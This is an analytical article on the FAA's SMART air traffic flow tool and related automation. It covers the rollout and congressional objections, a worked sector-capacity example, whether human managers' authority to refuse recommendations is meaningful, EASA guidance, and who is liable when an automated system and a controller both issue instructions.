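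SMART, the FAA's tool for managing traffic flows, combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where there will be more flights than the airspace can handle. It then suggests new routes or times. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act on it. Airlines then receive the proposed reroutes and can accept or decline them.

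Suppose that a sector can accept 12 new flights in each quarter of an hour. At 13:00 the forecast shows 16 flights entering between 16:15 and 16:30. All of them are still on the ground, at airports an hour's flight away. (The numbers are invented.)

| Time of entry | Forecast | If four departures wait | If two wait and two fly around the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00–16:15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16:15–16:30 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
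| 16:30–16:45 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 16:45–17:00 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The first plan delays one departure by 15 minutes and three by 30, a total of 105 minutes. The second delays one departure by 15 minutes and another by 30, and sends two flights on a route that is 6 minutes longer, a total of 57. The second plan burns more fuel and works only if the neighbouring sector has room, but both plans remove the traffic peak before it reaches the executive controller.

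The manager can check in seconds that a plan keeps the sector within its limit, because he only has to add up a column. Checking that it moves the right flights is harder, because there are 1,820 ways to choose 4 flights out of 16, even before deciding which should wait and which should fly around. He would also want an explanation if all four belonged to the same airline.

### Who decides, and what has happened since

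In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, insists that the traffic manager makes every decision and that SMART does not automate air traffic control. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. Buckendorf is right that controllers still keep the aircraft apart, but flow decisions determine how many aircraft they have to separate, so a bad one can still affect safety.

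The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not judge its effect on the workforce. By contrast, under EASA's guidance, an applicant should involve representatives of the end users from planning through to approval. The FAA could argue that SMART's users are traffic managers, not the controllers who talk to aircraft, although those controllers have to work with the result.

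The rollout has been fast, although Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI a week before the launch (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes a letter of 9 October in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide.

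On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en-route centers. A 90-day evaluation that began at launch would have had 40 days left. The FAA did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that House Democrats have also turned to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An outside audit would be useful because the FAA both regulates aviation safety and runs the air traffic service that uses SMART.

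Nelson reports in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that three days after the announcement, Duffy had to deny that SMART had caused a communications outage and a nationwide ground stop. Duffy repeated that SMART only gives people prompts for their decisions.

Evidence of benefit is still limited. The FAA credits SMART with rerouting 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total of 30 hours of flying time. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 200 flights nationwide. Delta Air Lines told the newspaper that 29 of its flights accepted reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November, and that FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

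### When formal authority is real

Managers could accept 86 per cent of recommendations whether or not they review them carefully. The eight refusals show that they can say no. Two groups of specialists see each recommendation first and may also have removed the worst ones. A comparison showing whether the eight refused recommendations were worse than the fifty accepted ones would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

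Local managers have time to consider a recommendation, and it needs their consent because the traffic stays as planned if they do nothing. But in the example, refusing becomes riskier as the afternoon goes on. The first of the 16 flights departs at 15:15, so the manager has over two hours to find another plan at 13:00 but only five minutes at 15:10, when refusing may mean sending the sector 16 flights. There may also be some pressure to agree, because a manager who refuses and then has a congested sector must explain himself, whereas one who accepts can point to the specialists, the command center and the software.

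A controller who supervises a machine in his own sector is limited mainly by time. In an example based on DLR's figures, if DIRC handled 26 flights an hour and gave each one three instructions, it would send 78 an hour, or one every 46 seconds. People in DLR's interface test took about 19 seconds to deal with a request from DIRC. At that speed, checking every instruction would take 25 minutes of each hour, on top of the controller's own flights. He would have the right to override any of them but would probably examine only some. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers accepted more advice when traffic was heavy.

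EASA acknowledges in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Regulators have already decided that it is not realistic in the last half minute before a possible collision, when pilots must follow TCAS over the controller. For earlier stages, a regulator could test in a simulator whether controllers can use their right to override in time. The machine would send some wrong instructions, and researchers would count how many the controller reversed before separation was lost.

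### Who is liable when both acted

EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, with the end user accountable for the operation. Suppose a 2B system and a controller each issue an instruction to resolve the same conflict, as in the crossing example. Read strictly, EASA's position makes the controller accountable for both instructions, even though his own was safe and he may not have had time to see the system's.

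Who pays damages or faces prosecution depends on national law, and usually on who could have prevented the harm, not only on who is accountable for the operation. If the machine's plan to delay aircraft B had been on the controller's screen for two minutes before he instructed aircraft A, his legal position would be weak. If the system sent the instruction without showing it to him, the fault would lie more with its designers and the provider that accepted the design. If the provider had given him more aircraft than one person can monitor, its managers would share the blame, as investigators of the Überlingen collision concluded about night staffing in Zurich. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a person injured by a defective system will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence.

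Such cases would depend on evidence of what information each side had. EASA's guidance includes data recording to support accident investigations. For shared control, the recording would need to show what was on the controller's screen and when, and which instructions went out.

The difficulty with SMART is the number of people involved. Specialists, the command center, local managers and airlines can each stop a recommendation, and each may assume that somebody else has checked it. If the forecast is wrong and 20 flights reach a sector that can take 12, the executive controller, who had no part in the decision, has to keep them apart.

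The regulators have not yet said who is responsible at Level 3. EASA noted in 2024 that giving a system full authority would require reconsidering accountability, and in September 2026 it still listed this as a question for authorities to raise. Verkade describes ARGOS as "solely responsible" for basic traffic in its third stage. The FAA's principle is meant to prevent this kind of wording, since ARGOS cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If Finck is right that a controller cannot be liable for flights he does not see, the provider is the most obvious candidate, because it chooses which traffic the system receives, who stands by and when the system has to stop.
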